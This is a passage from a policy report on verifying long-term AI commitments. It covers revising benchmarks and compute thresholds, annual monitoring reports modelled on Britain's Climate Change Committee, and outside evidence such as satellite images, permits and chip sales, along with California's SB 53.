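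The meaning of spending and capacity figures still changes over time. At 2 percent inflation, the EU's 20 billion euros in 2030 would buy what about 15.8 billion bought in 2018, when its plan began. Computing has become much cheaper since 2018, so a budget that shrinks in real terms can still pay for more hardware. Capacity figures also depend on numerical precision, because many chips perform more operations per second when they calculate with less precise numbers. A total such as China's 1,590 EFLOPS is comparable from year to year only if the ministry always counts at the same precision.

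Over a long period, the bigger problem is that what counts as AI spending changes. As AI spreads into ordinary products such as hospital scanners, more spending can fall into the category even if nobody buys an extra machine. A monitor should be suspicious when total AI spending jumps but employment, chip purchases and electricity use do not.

### Changing the measure without changing the promise

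None of the four measures will stay valid for 20 years without repairs. The party or monitor that runs a measure has to prepare for repairs from the start, because some of the information needed for them will later disappear.

Whoever runs the measure should begin by publishing each model's result on each task, not just the average. If somebody finds a faulty task in 2031, they can remove it and recalculate every score back to 2026. Ho and colleagues had to work with averages in their 2025 paper because more detailed results aren't published for many benchmarks. The tasks themselves can stay secret. METR keeps about 85 percent of its tasks private but publishes data on the results.

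When a monitor adopts a new measure, it should keep using the old one alongside it for a period. METR did this in January 2026, when it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and moved to different testing software. It ran five models on the old tasks with both kinds of software and found that the software accounted for only a small part of the changes in its estimates. But it re-estimated just 14 of the 33 models in the old series, partly because some were no longer available. A monitor should therefore run new tests on older models while those models are still available.

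The overlap also has to begin before the old test becomes saturated. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged collection as nearly saturated, only weeks after its release.

When enough models have been tested on more than one benchmark, statistical methods can place the benchmarks on a common scale. Ho and colleagues (2025) did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks by estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model should score 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two, so no single benchmark has to cover the whole period. The method works reasonably well for long trends but is weak at detecting acceleration. In simulations with no acceleration, it still detected one 38 percent of the time on average.

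When a measure is revised, past values need restating, which can change who has kept a promise. GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes in METR's old series and has one of 214 minutes in the new series. Suppose OpenAI had promised not to release a model with a horizon above three hours. GPT-5 would have been within the limit when it came out and over it five months later, although the model was the same. The commitment should therefore name the version of the measure that applies on each date. The monitor should keep both series public, with the date and reason for each change, and should not reopen an old verdict because the test has improved.

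### Who may revise a threshold

Changing a limit requires a decision about the commitment itself, unlike restating a measurement, which is a technical task. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends reviewing thresholds at least once a year, since they can become too loose or too strict. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), lowering a limit as fast as training efficiency improves would keep it tied to the same capabilities, though other changes, such as society adapting to AI, may justify raising it.

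Companies could use revisions to a measure to loosen their commitments. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet any condition for lifting a limit, whatever the condition's purpose. They would have the same reason to push for a more convenient measure. A company about to cross a limit can argue that the test is out of date, and that argument is hard to refuse because it will often be right.

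Refusing all revision does not solve this, because a fixed limit on computation allows more capable AI as algorithms improve. The rule for when reviewers cannot agree is therefore important. Under the illustrative rule below, the limit tightens by default.

> The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP in 2027 and falls to a third of its previous value each January. A review body of five people, none with a financial interest in an AI company, may replace the factor of 3 with a rate it has measured using the method in the annex. Raising the limit requires four votes, published evidence and 12 months' notice. No revision affects a claim that has already fallen due.

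After five cuts the limit would be about 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the true rate of progress were sixfold a year and the body never acted, the strongest permitted models would still gain the equivalent of 32 times more computation in five years, compared with 7,776 times without the cuts. If the true rate were only twofold a year, the limit would end up about 7.6 times stricter than intended.

The annex is important because the published estimates vary so widely. A body friendly to the industry could cite the bottom of the range in Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper and choose a factor of 1, which would freeze the limit, while a hostile body could choose 50 from the same paper. The drafters should therefore fix the method in advance. For example, they could require a yearly test of the best model trained below the limit, using tasks chosen at the start and replaced only after a period in which the old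 and new tasks are both used.

As the limit falls, this rule covers more developers, including universities, and smaller runs that are easier to hide. Eventually the limit would be too low to enforce, and the parties would have to rely mainly on tests of what models can do, which have all the problems of benchmarks.

Those who commit to building something may be tempted to make the target easier to reach. A rule that any new target must be at least as specific as the old one would have stopped Japan's council from dropping its 90 percent threshold for robots. If a government keeps the right to revise its targets, an outside monitor can still measure progress against the old ones.

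## Writing monitoring reports on fixed dates

A monitoring report is a dated publication that states progress against a commitment, using the same measures each time. If the targets later change, an outside monitor can measure progress against the old ones only if somebody recorded them, and the results so far, before the change. Yearly reports on Japan's robot programme would have shown the 2030 targets, and how close the teams were to meeting them, in about five editions before the council deleted those targets.

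A series of assessments also shows trends that a single one can hide. Installers put about 52,000 heat pumps into existing British homes in 2025, 7 percent more than in 2024, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026). Growth in 2024 had been 56 percent, so the yearly increase fell from roughly 17,000 heat pumps to 3,400.

Reports should be due on fixed dates because a government that chooses when to report can wait for good news. If everyone knows the date in advance, a missing report will draw attention, and a minister has to be ready to explain it.

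### The Climate Change Committee

The most developed model comes from British climate policy. The Climate Change Act 2008 established the Climate Change Committee as an independent body to advise the UK's governments on emissions targets. The committee must also report to Parliament on progress every year.

The committee measures that progress mainly against carbon budgets, which are legal limits on the country's total greenhouse gas emissions over five years. The fourth covers 2023 to 2027 and allows 1,950 million tonnes, with other gases converted to the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. The UK had used 1,124 million tonnes by the end of 2025, which leaves 826 million for 2026 and 2027, or 413 million a year. Emissions in 2025 were about 367 million tonnes on the same basis, so the UK will very probably meet this budget.

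Parliament sets the budgets long before they begin. Zemo's *Government publishes response to Seventh Carbon Budget + receives approval from Parliament* (June 2026) reported that Parliament had voted the seventh budget, for 2038 to 2042, into law. Few of the ministers who proposed it will be in office then, so they had little reason to choose a limit that would be easy for them to meet. Because several budgets are in force at once, the government of the day always has an interim target close enough to matter to it.

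However, limits set early can go out of date, as compute thresholds do. Parliament set the fourth and fifth budgets before the UK adopted its target of net zero emissions by 2050, and the committee warns that only meeting those budgets would leave the country off course for net zero. It therefore reports against both the legal budgets and a stricter target for 2030, which lets it say that the government is meeting the budgets but that they are no longer enough.

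The Climate Change Committee reports to Parliament at almost the same time every year. Its *Progress in reducing emissions* (2025) reached Parliament on 25 June 2025, and the next edition on 24 June 2026. For the 2026 edition, the committee stopped counting new policies on 27 May. It listed strategies the government had promised but not yet published, and gave no credit for them.

The government then has a legal duty to reply. The UK government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025) came out on 29 October 2025, about four months after the report it answered, and addressed all 43 of the committee's recommendations to the UK government. The following June, the committee graded progress on them. It found good progress on 8, moderate progress on 13, some but insufficient progress on 17 and none on 4, and considered it too early to judge the last one. A duty to reply does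 not ensure that a government acts, since nearly half of the recommendations had led to too little progress or none, but each failure is now on record alongside what ministers said they would do.

### Results and plans

The committee reports the emissions cuts already achieved separately from its opinion of the government's plans, which is the system's most useful feature for a long-term promise. The UK has promised to cut emissions by at least 68 percent from their 1990 level by 2030. The committee calculated the further cut this requires, compared with what would happen without the policies it was assessing, and rated the plans for each part of that cut.

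| Rating | Meaning | Share of the cut still needed by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | Funding, timetable and other necessary conditions are in place | 44% |
| Some risks | The plan may need some adjustment | 15% |
| Significant risks | The plan is unfinished or needs more work | 19% |
| Insufficient | The plan is missing, clearly inadequate or unfunded | 4% |
| Not covered | The government's overall plan leaves this part out | 17% |

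The shares add up to 99 percent because of rounding. The UK would reach a cut of 60 percent if only the plans in the top two rows worked, and 65 percent if everything in the government's plan worked, which is still short of the promised 68.

The UK met its first three carbon budgets and is well on the way to meeting the fourth, but the ratings of its plans show, four years ahead, that it will probably miss the 2030 target unless policy changes. Reports on an AI build target also need to rate plans separately from results, because data centres take years to build and a shortfall in 2030 will already be unavoidable by 2028 or so. For a restraint commitment, the yearly result would be that nobody had found a forbidden training run, and the rating of plans would cover whether the inspectors had enough staff and access to find one.

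The ratings are partly a matter of opinion. The committee sometimes splits a single government policy into parts it considers more and less risky, and ministers may well disagree with where it draws the line. But the committee publishes its criteria, so a critic can apply them and argue about a particular case.

### When one party judges the others

The United States produces a much older kind of yearly report, in which one party to a set of agreements judges the others. By law, the president must send Congress an annual assessment of whether countries are keeping their arms-control agreements. The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) covers 2024. The department prepares the report with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence, so it can use satellite images, intercepted messages and other secret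 evidence that an independent committee would not normally see.

The department uses "violation" when the US government has determined that a binding agreement was breached. If the facts or the law remain uncertain, it records a "compliance concern". For promises without legal force, it uses "adherence" rather than "compliance". An American report on the non-binding White House Accord could use the same terms.

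The department also makes an entry when it has nothing new to add, so readers know that somebody looked. Under Burma, for example, it found no evidence of a nuclear violation in 2024, repeated its old worry about past secrecy and noted that there were no new concerns. Because the format stays much the same, outsiders can also spot changes. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) lists important passages that were not in the 2018 edition.

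The weakness is obvious from the chapter on the United States, which the law also requires. The department found that the United States had kept all its obligations. Yet in 2024 the country was withholding data and notifications it owed Russia under the New START nuclear treaty, and refusing to facilitate Russian inspections. The department calls these steps lawful countermeasures to Russian violations, and it may be right. But a Russian report on the same year would be very unlikely to reach the same verdict, and no neutral body wrote one. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* argued that an earlier edition blamed other countries while offering little evidence. Part of the problem is that the department can put both its findings and its evidence into secret annexes.

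### What exists for AI

There is nothing yet for AI that resembles the British climate system. Governments and independent bodies have published several assessments of AI plans, most of them once. (Companies also publish reports that the law requires of them, which a later section covers.)

The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has a note on each of the 27 member states. It draws on a survey and interviews from 2024 but came out in November 2025, so its information was at least ten months old when it was published. The OECD describes the survey as ad hoc. The report is a useful baseline, but showing a trend would require a second edition with the same questions.

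The United States published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A year later, in *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, checked all 103 of the plan's recommendations against public evidence. It found that by 27 August 2026 the government had completed an administrative output for 7 and partly carried out 54. Work was in progress on 9, and the remaining 33 were "not publicly verifiable".

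The government had carried out at least part of 61 recommendations, or 59 percent of the total, but had completed only 7 percent of the total, so supporters and critics can each cite a true figure. Even the completed ones are "administrative outputs", such as a published guideline or a new purchasing scheme. The Wilson Center found much less evidence of workers trained or infrastructure running. For example, the Commerce Department had received 78 applications to its AI export programme but had not publicly named any priority export packages. Agencies had chosen federal sites for data centres, but the public record showed none completed. The centre attributes this partly to how hard it has become to build anything large in America.

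On 29 January 2026, a year after its plan began, the UK government reported in *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) that, by its own assessment, it had met 38 of 50 commitments. It also launched a public dashboard showing the status of each one, built by a data science team in the prime minister's office, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* Outside commentators were friendly but less impressed. *AI report card update* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, notes that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. The industry association techUK welcomed the progress under the headline *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026).

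The British government graded its own work, while an outside body graded the American plan and required public proof. The results, 38 out of 50 in Britain and 7 out of 103 in America, therefore don't show that Britain did ten times better.

The bigger problem with the British count is that starting something can look like achieving it. The government lists among its achievements that it has "designated" five AI Growth Zones, areas where it wants companies to build data centres, but says elsewhere in the same document that these must still move "from designation to delivery". In an accompanying infographic, it reports 68 billion pounds of investment "pledged", which companies have yet to spend. It also counts a million AI courses delivered towards a goal of training 10 million workers, so somebody who took four short courses could count four times.

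Some of the British figures do measure results. A third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service are now AI-assisted, which shows that hospitals use the technology, though not that patients are better off. The best figure is for AI computing capacity, which rose from 2 exaFLOPS in 2024 to 21 in 2025, with a target of 420 for 2030. Anyone can check progress next year because the starting point, current value and target are in the same unit. The government's promised "twentyfold" expansion must be measured from 2025 rather than 2024, since 420 is twenty times 21.

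The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to a regular international series. More than 100 experts contribute to it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. Each edition reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. The report does not assess whether governments or companies have kept their commitments. A monitor can still use it to decide whether a commitment covers the right risks, much as the Climate Change Committee draws on climate science but assesses the government's progress itself.

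### How a series breaks down

The most common problem is that parties send their information late. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, governments were due to file new national plans by February 2025, but only 64 parties had done so by 30 September, according to the UN climate secretariat's 2025 synthesis report. An office that waited for every plan would have published nothing by then, while using only the plans received, without saying so, would have presented fewer than a third of the parties as the whole world. It is better to publish on the promised date and include a row for every party, even those that sent nothing, showing how many days overdue each submission is. This may not make parties submit sooner, but it keeps the late ones in the record.

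Published figures can also change for honest reasons. In 2025 the Climate Change Committee expected that British emissions, including the country's share of international flights and shipping, had fallen to half their 1990 level in 2024. Statisticians then lowered their estimate of emissions in 1990, so the halfway mark moved to 2025. The committee explained this in a note. Because the government had adopted a new plan, the committee also warned that the percentages in its ratings were not comparable with the previous year's, and gave the change in tonnes instead.

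Revisions to provisional figures can erase a small yearly change. Provisional figures for British emissions have differed from the final ones by up to 2 percent in recent years, though usually by much less, and the fall in 2025 was 1.8 percent. A monitor of AI investment or computing capacity should publish the size of past revisions too, so that nobody reports a small change as certain before the figures are final.

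Regular reporting sometimes stops. Under New START, the United States and Russia owed each other updated data on their nuclear forces twice a year, and the United States began to withhold its updates in 2023. AI plans are even easier to abandon, because most of them have no treaty or law behind them. A new government can announce a new plan with new targets, after which nobody updates the dashboard for the old one. To guard against this, the monitor should deposit every edition and its data with a library or another institution that the government does not run, so that somebody else could continue the series.

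### A model contents page

The Climate Change Committee's report has chapters on emissions, the government's plan, signs of delivery, policy and household costs, followed by recommendations and grading criteria. A report on AI commitments could follow much the same order. The right-hand column below shows what a 2026 edition might contain for the British computing target.

| Part | What it contains | Example: UK computing capacity |
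|---|---|---|
| 1. The commitment | Exact wording, and every change since it began | 420 exaFLOPS by 2030 |
| 2. Results | Latest value with all earlier ones, and the likely error | 2 in 2024, 21 in 2025, then the 2026 figure |
| 3. Expected path | The value that would be on course this year | About 38, if capacity grows at a steady rate |
| 4. Plans | A rating for each project, with its funding and due date | Cambridge supercomputer expansion, due by spring 2026: running or late? |
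| 5. Claims without proof | What the party reports but nobody outside has checked | Investment that companies have pledged but not spent |
| 6. Missing information | Who sent nothing, and how late they are | Any data centre operator that did not answer |
| 7. Corrections | Old and new figures side by side, with the reason | Any change in how officials count operations per second |
| 8. Last year's recommendations | The party's reply to each, and what it has done since | A grade and a reason for each one |
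| 9. New recommendations | Who should act, and by when they must reply | For example, publish yearly capacity targets to 2030 |
| Annex | Grading criteria, closing date, authors, funders and full data | The same criteria as last year, or a list of changes |

To grow twentyfold in the five years from 2025, capacity must rise by about 82 percent a year, since the fifth root of 20 is about 1.82. The expected path in part 3 is therefore 38 exaFLOPS in 2026, 70 in 2027, 127 in 2028 and 231 in 2029. Real capacity will grow in jumps, as each large machine starts up, so a shortfall in one year may be harmless if a funded machine is due the next. This is another reason to print results and plans side by side.

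### Author, money, frequency and access

Ideally, the reports should be written by a legally protected body that has no role in promoting the AI industry. A ministry knows more about its own projects, but it will be tempted to count launches as progress. The two can share the work if the ministry supplies the data by a fixed date and the independent body grades it. Where no such body exists, a think tank or university can do much of the work from public sources, as the Wilson Center did. However, public sources may not show whether officials did the work in private or never started, so the Wilson Center could only record 33 recommendations as unverifiable.

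The easiest way to weaken an independent author is through its funding. A grant that lasts at least five years, and that the government cannot cut after a bad report, is safer than one that needs approval every year. Think tanks can also lose their donors. The Wilson Center itself suggests that Congress require a regular public report on the 103 recommendations, so the series would no longer depend on one institution's interest. The OECD's work on the EU plan received funding from the European Commission, which co-wrote the plan. That does not discredit the findings, but readers should be told on the first page.

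A full report once a year is probably right for most commitments, because more frequent verdicts would mostly reflect noise and revisions. Some AI measures change too fast for a yearly edition, though. The FrontierMath test described earlier was useful for about 14 months, so a yearly report might have shown it once before it had to be replaced. The *International AI Safety Report* had a similar problem and added two shorter updates in late 2025 between its full editions. A monitor could likewise publish new measurements every quarter and save its judgement for the yearly report.

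Everyone should be able to read the report and download the data. Where the evidence has to stay secret, the public edition should still list the claim, state the finding and name who saw the evidence, such as a parliamentary committee. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether a finding was kept secret or never made.

The commitment should include the reporting timetable. For example, the parties could send their data by 31 March, the monitor could publish its report by 30 June, and the government or company could reply by 31 October. If no reply came, the monitor would publish a list of the unanswered recommendations on 1 November, with the name of the minister or executive responsible for each.

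## Gathering evidence from outside

The data a party submits by 31 March are only its own account. A monitor can check them against outside evidence, some of which it can get without the party's permission.

In arms control, "national technical means" are methods a state can use to check compliance without the other side's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five for AI. A state can look for data centres from above, monitor energy use, analyse customs records, follow large payments, and encourage insiders to report violations (covered in a later section). Governments can also obtain electricity data by espionage and require banks to flag unusual purchases. Journalists and auditors can do neither, but they can use public substitutes.

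| Evidence | What it shows | Usual error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Buildings and cooling equipment, and when they appeared | Mistaking one kind of equipment for another; missing small sites | Free if old or coarse; up to several thousand dollars for a recent, sharp image |
| Power supply and permits | Planned or connected capacity | Plans change after the permit | Mostly time spent searching local records |
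| Chip production | Roughly how many AI chips exist | Wrong prices or mix of products | Analysts' time, and some paid market research |
| Customs data | Which countries the hardware goes to | Vague product codes; unrecorded trade | Official totals are mostly free; details of shipments often cost money |
| Company accounts | Spending and sales | AI mixed with other business | Free for listed companies |
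| Procurement notices and job advertisements | Purchases and hiring that somebody intends | The plan may come to nothing | Free, but somebody has to save copies |

### Buildings and cooling

In a sharp image, a large AI data centre looks different from a warehouse. The chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof, in rows of units with fans on top. Backup generators line the building, and a substation connects it to the grid. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres relies on these three features together.

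A series of images can also show whether construction is on schedule. In October 2024 the builder Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared Khazna's announcements with images of the site. A free image from the day before the announcement showed disturbed ground, so the first claim was true. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but images showed unfinished foundations that month and steel only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But it had also promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, and by April it expected to finish an "initial project phase" in December 2026.

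It is harder to tell whether a finished building is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a site in Inner Mongolia where land clearing began in October 2023. Epoch judged the first building operational in June 2025, because it was structurally complete and coloured streaks in the image suggested that some of its fans were turning. In March 2026 there was water vapour above that building's cooling towers but none above a newer building, where a crane was still standing. Epoch did not count the newer building as operational until May. By August three buildings were running, with an estimated 170 MW of power available to the computing equipment.

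Epoch often estimates a data centre's IT power from its cooling equipment. It counts the cooling units, multiplies by the heat that a unit of that type and size can remove, and subtracts an allowance for heat from other equipment. For example, one building at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model gives 210.5 MW of cooling for the building, close to the figure of about 212 MW implied by the water flow stated in a permit.

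Most estimates are less exact. Epoch's analysis suggests that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it estimates 100 MW, the true figure is probably between 71 and 140 MW. Epoch also adjusted its model to fit known cases, so the model may be less accurate for unfamiliar designs. The largest errors come from misidentified equipment. Epoch once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for the building's size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

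The database is also incomplete. Epoch estimated that it covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are in the United States. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch's data, treated the figures for China as a lower bound.

A monitor can keep costs down by starting with free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite. Their ten-metre resolution is enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes a resolution of about 30 centimetres. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars, so the monitor can wait to buy one until a building looks nearly finished. The monitor will also need somebody trained to read the images.

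### Power supply and permits

Permits can supply some of the information missing from images. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit gives their number and capacity. Companies often install enough backup power for the whole site, so the total capacity gives a rough estimate of the site's peak demand. This estimate is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup power.

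A permit also sets limits that outsiders can check. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the AI company xAI was offered permits in 2024 for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. An image from October shows 12. Outside evidence worked well here because the turbines are large and stand outdoors.

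Information from local utilities can be more precise than estimates from images. The Memphis utility announced that xAI had requested 300 MW in total, whereas Epoch's estimates from the cooling equipment range from about 200 to 500 MW.

It is best to compare several sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates, between 139 and 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. Such agreement is reassuring only if the sources are independent. A press release, a news story based on it and the company's permit application may all repeat one person's mistake.

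### Chips, trade and company accounts

Images cover one site at a time. To estimate total AI computing capacity, analysts can start with chip sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data divides Nvidia's revenue from each generation of AI chips by an estimated price.

Estimates of chip sales based on revenue depend heavily on the assumed price. Epoch attributes about 126 billion dollars of revenue to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which would be 5 million chips at 25,000 dollars each or 4.2 million at 30,000 dollars. Epoch's model estimates that 4.3 million were sold outside China by October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said 4 million. For the next generation, Blackwell, Epoch estimated 2.54 million, about 15 percent less than Huang's 3 million.

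These errors are fairly small, but the revenue data and the figures used to check the model both come from Nvidia. Data from suppliers offer a more independent test, because Nvidia cannot sell more chips than the available parts allow. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* compares estimated production with the supply of wafers, packaging and memory.

Customs data give only a rough picture of where AI hardware goes because the product codes don't separate it from other goods. The Federal Reserve found that recorded American imports of graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, were far below what Nvidia's production would suggest. One likely reason is that many arrive inside servers, which have a different code. Counting broader categories that include laptops would overstate the AI trade.

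Two countries may also record the same trade differently. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers this consistent with smuggling. Differences in classification could explain part of the gap, so it is a reason to investigate rather than proof of smuggling.

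Unrecorded trade can make a national total very uncertain. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced diverted chips through six months of government records and warned that its count almost certainly understates the real number. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China in breach of American export rules by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

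These estimates allow a rough test of the 1,590 EFLOPS that China's industry ministry reported for 2025. Epoch's figures imply that China had made or legally imported about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and smuggled chips raise the total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million. If the ministry counts 8-bit operations, these chips would provide about 2,900 to 5,500 EFLOPS, and the official total looks far too low. If it counts 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs half as fast, the range is 1,500 to 2,800 EFLOPS, and the official total is plausible. An observer would have to find out which operations the ministry counts before disputing its figure.

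Company accounts are the obvious evidence for a promise to spend money. Auditors have usually checked the annual figures of listed companies, but the totals may include other business. Amazon's capital spending, for example, also pays for warehouses. Outside cost estimates can be circular. Epoch puts the cost of Horinger at 6.4 billion dollars, but it calculates this by multiplying the site's IT power by 38 billion dollars per gigawatt, so the figure can't show what Huawei spent. The ratio is more useful for checking reported spending against capacity. A company that reports spending 38 billion dollars on AI data centres should have roughly one gigawatt of IT power once they are finished.

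Procurement notices are useful mainly for public projects, since private companies rarely publish anything similar. A notice can give the machine, price and delivery date that a government has agreed to, but the machine may arrive late or not at all. Job advertisements are weaker evidence. If a company has promised to build a safety-testing team and advertises no such jobs for two years, a journalist has good reason to ask about it, but the company may have moved existing staff into the team. Advertisements also disappear from websites within weeks, so anyone monitoring a 20-year promise has to save them as they appear.

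### From power to computation

Once an observer has estimated a site's IT power, four steps give the computation it could perform in a day:

FLOP per day = (P / p) × c × u × 86,400

Here P is the site's IT power, p is the power needed per chip (including its share of the servers and network), c is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and u is utilisation, the share of that peak the site achieves. There are 86,400 seconds in a day.

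An illustrative site with 100 MW of IT power can power 50,000 chips that need 2 kW each. If each chip has a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the site's peak is 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilisation, it performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. It would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 25,000 seconds, or just under seven hours.

Epoch's figures for real sites can replace the assumptions about chips. The table below shows Horinger and the Omaha site described in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, both scaled to 100 MW. It still assumes 40 percent utilisation.

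| Chips as at | Power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents in 100 MW | FLOP per day | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative site | 2.0 kW | 50,500 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.9 hours |
| Huawei Horinger, August 2026 | 2.1 kW | 47,600 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.4 hours |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | 1.2 kW | 84,000 | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 hours |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 0.44 kW | 229,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 hours |

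The real range is wider, because the power estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 and utilisation could be perhaps 20 to 60 percent. Across the two sets of 2026 chips, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP could then take from about 2 to 21 hours. These estimates all assume 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch believes most frontier training runs use. Wasil and colleagues also warn that converting energy into FLOP is imprecise and may reveal only large violations.

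Press reports often give a data centre's total power, including cooling and other equipment, which is easy to mistake for its IT power, the part used for computing. Total power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so a "100 MW data centre" may have only 77 MW for computing.

The conversion from power to computing capacity also goes out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since 2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. If both trends continue, computing capacity per megawatt at the largest sites will double about every 23 months. A monitor should therefore update its chip figures every year, even for a site whose power has not changed.

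### Why build targets are easier to check

A party with a build target usually wants people to find what it has built, so it will announce the location, and an observer can then check the buildings, cooling and power supply. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the amount of computing power, and a clear definition of how to count it would reduce that. Britain's target of 420 exaFLOPS by 2030 would take about 212,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch's method of counting. Nvidia's data sheets normally give a speed twice as high, which applies only to a special kind of calculation. If British officials use those figures, 106,000 would be enough. If the target were met with the 2026 chips in the table, an observer might have to look for anything from 130 to 450 MW of IT power.

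A restraint commitment is much harder to check from outside. Suppose a company may run a 100 MW site but has promised not to train any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. It could break that promise in one day and use the site to answer customers' questions for the rest of the year. Epoch's page on Horinger draws on only seven high-resolution images. Even with more frequent images, turning fans would show only that the chips are working, not what they are computing. Thermal images have the same limit. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take them at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which could help to show whether a building is in use.

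Outsiders may not know which developer is using a set of chips, and therefore whose commitment applies. Epoch AI's *Overview* of its data on chip ownership notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. The location of the machines does not show who uses them either, because customers can use many of them remotely, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as a user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative, even though Google owns the chips.

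A promise not to build large data centres is easier to check than a promise not to train large models, because construction is visible, so Wasil and colleagues treat unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs as separate violations. But a ban on building is harder to confirm than a build target, because an observer must establish that no forbidden site exists anywhere rather than find the promised one. Epoch's database omits roughly half of the world's AI computing capacity, so the absence of a forbidden site from it is very weak evidence that none exists. To learn what the chips at a known site are computing, an observer needs the operator's records, information from people who work there, or inspectors with access to the machines.

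## Checking companies from the inside

Satellite images can't show whether a company tested a model before its staff began using it, or what managers did when a test went badly. How much a checker can find out about this depends on the access that the law or the company allows.

Suppose a company promises to test whether each new model can get around its safeguards before any employee uses the model for real work. The table shows how six kinds of access would help check that promise.

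| Access | What it could establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | The company has a rule that requires the test | Whether anybody follows the rule |
| Confidential report to a regulator | The company's own account of its tests and their results | Whether the account is complete |
| Outside test of a finished model | Whether that version gets around the safeguards during the test | Whether staff had already used it, or use other versions |
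| Audit of internal controls | Whether records show a test before each internal launch | Whether the test was any good, and what nobody recorded |
| Embedded evaluator during training | Whether staff run the test properly and act on the result | Anything outside the agreed access |
| Protected whistleblower | A test that managers skipped or hid | Anything that employees do not notice or dare not report |

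These measures work best together. An auditor needs a framework to check the company against, and a regulator can compare a whistleblower's tip with the company's confidential reports.

### What companies must publish and report

California was the first American state to pass a safety law for frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, available in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

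These larger developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. With each new model, developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

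The most useful provision for a monitor requires a company to follow its own framework. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can sue for up to 1 million dollars per violation. A voluntary promise therefore becomes enforceable once a company writes it into the framework. Each penalty is small, at most 0.2 percent of yearly revenue even for the smallest company in this group. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could legally weaken a 20-year promise after one year, so a monitor should keep every version and compare them.

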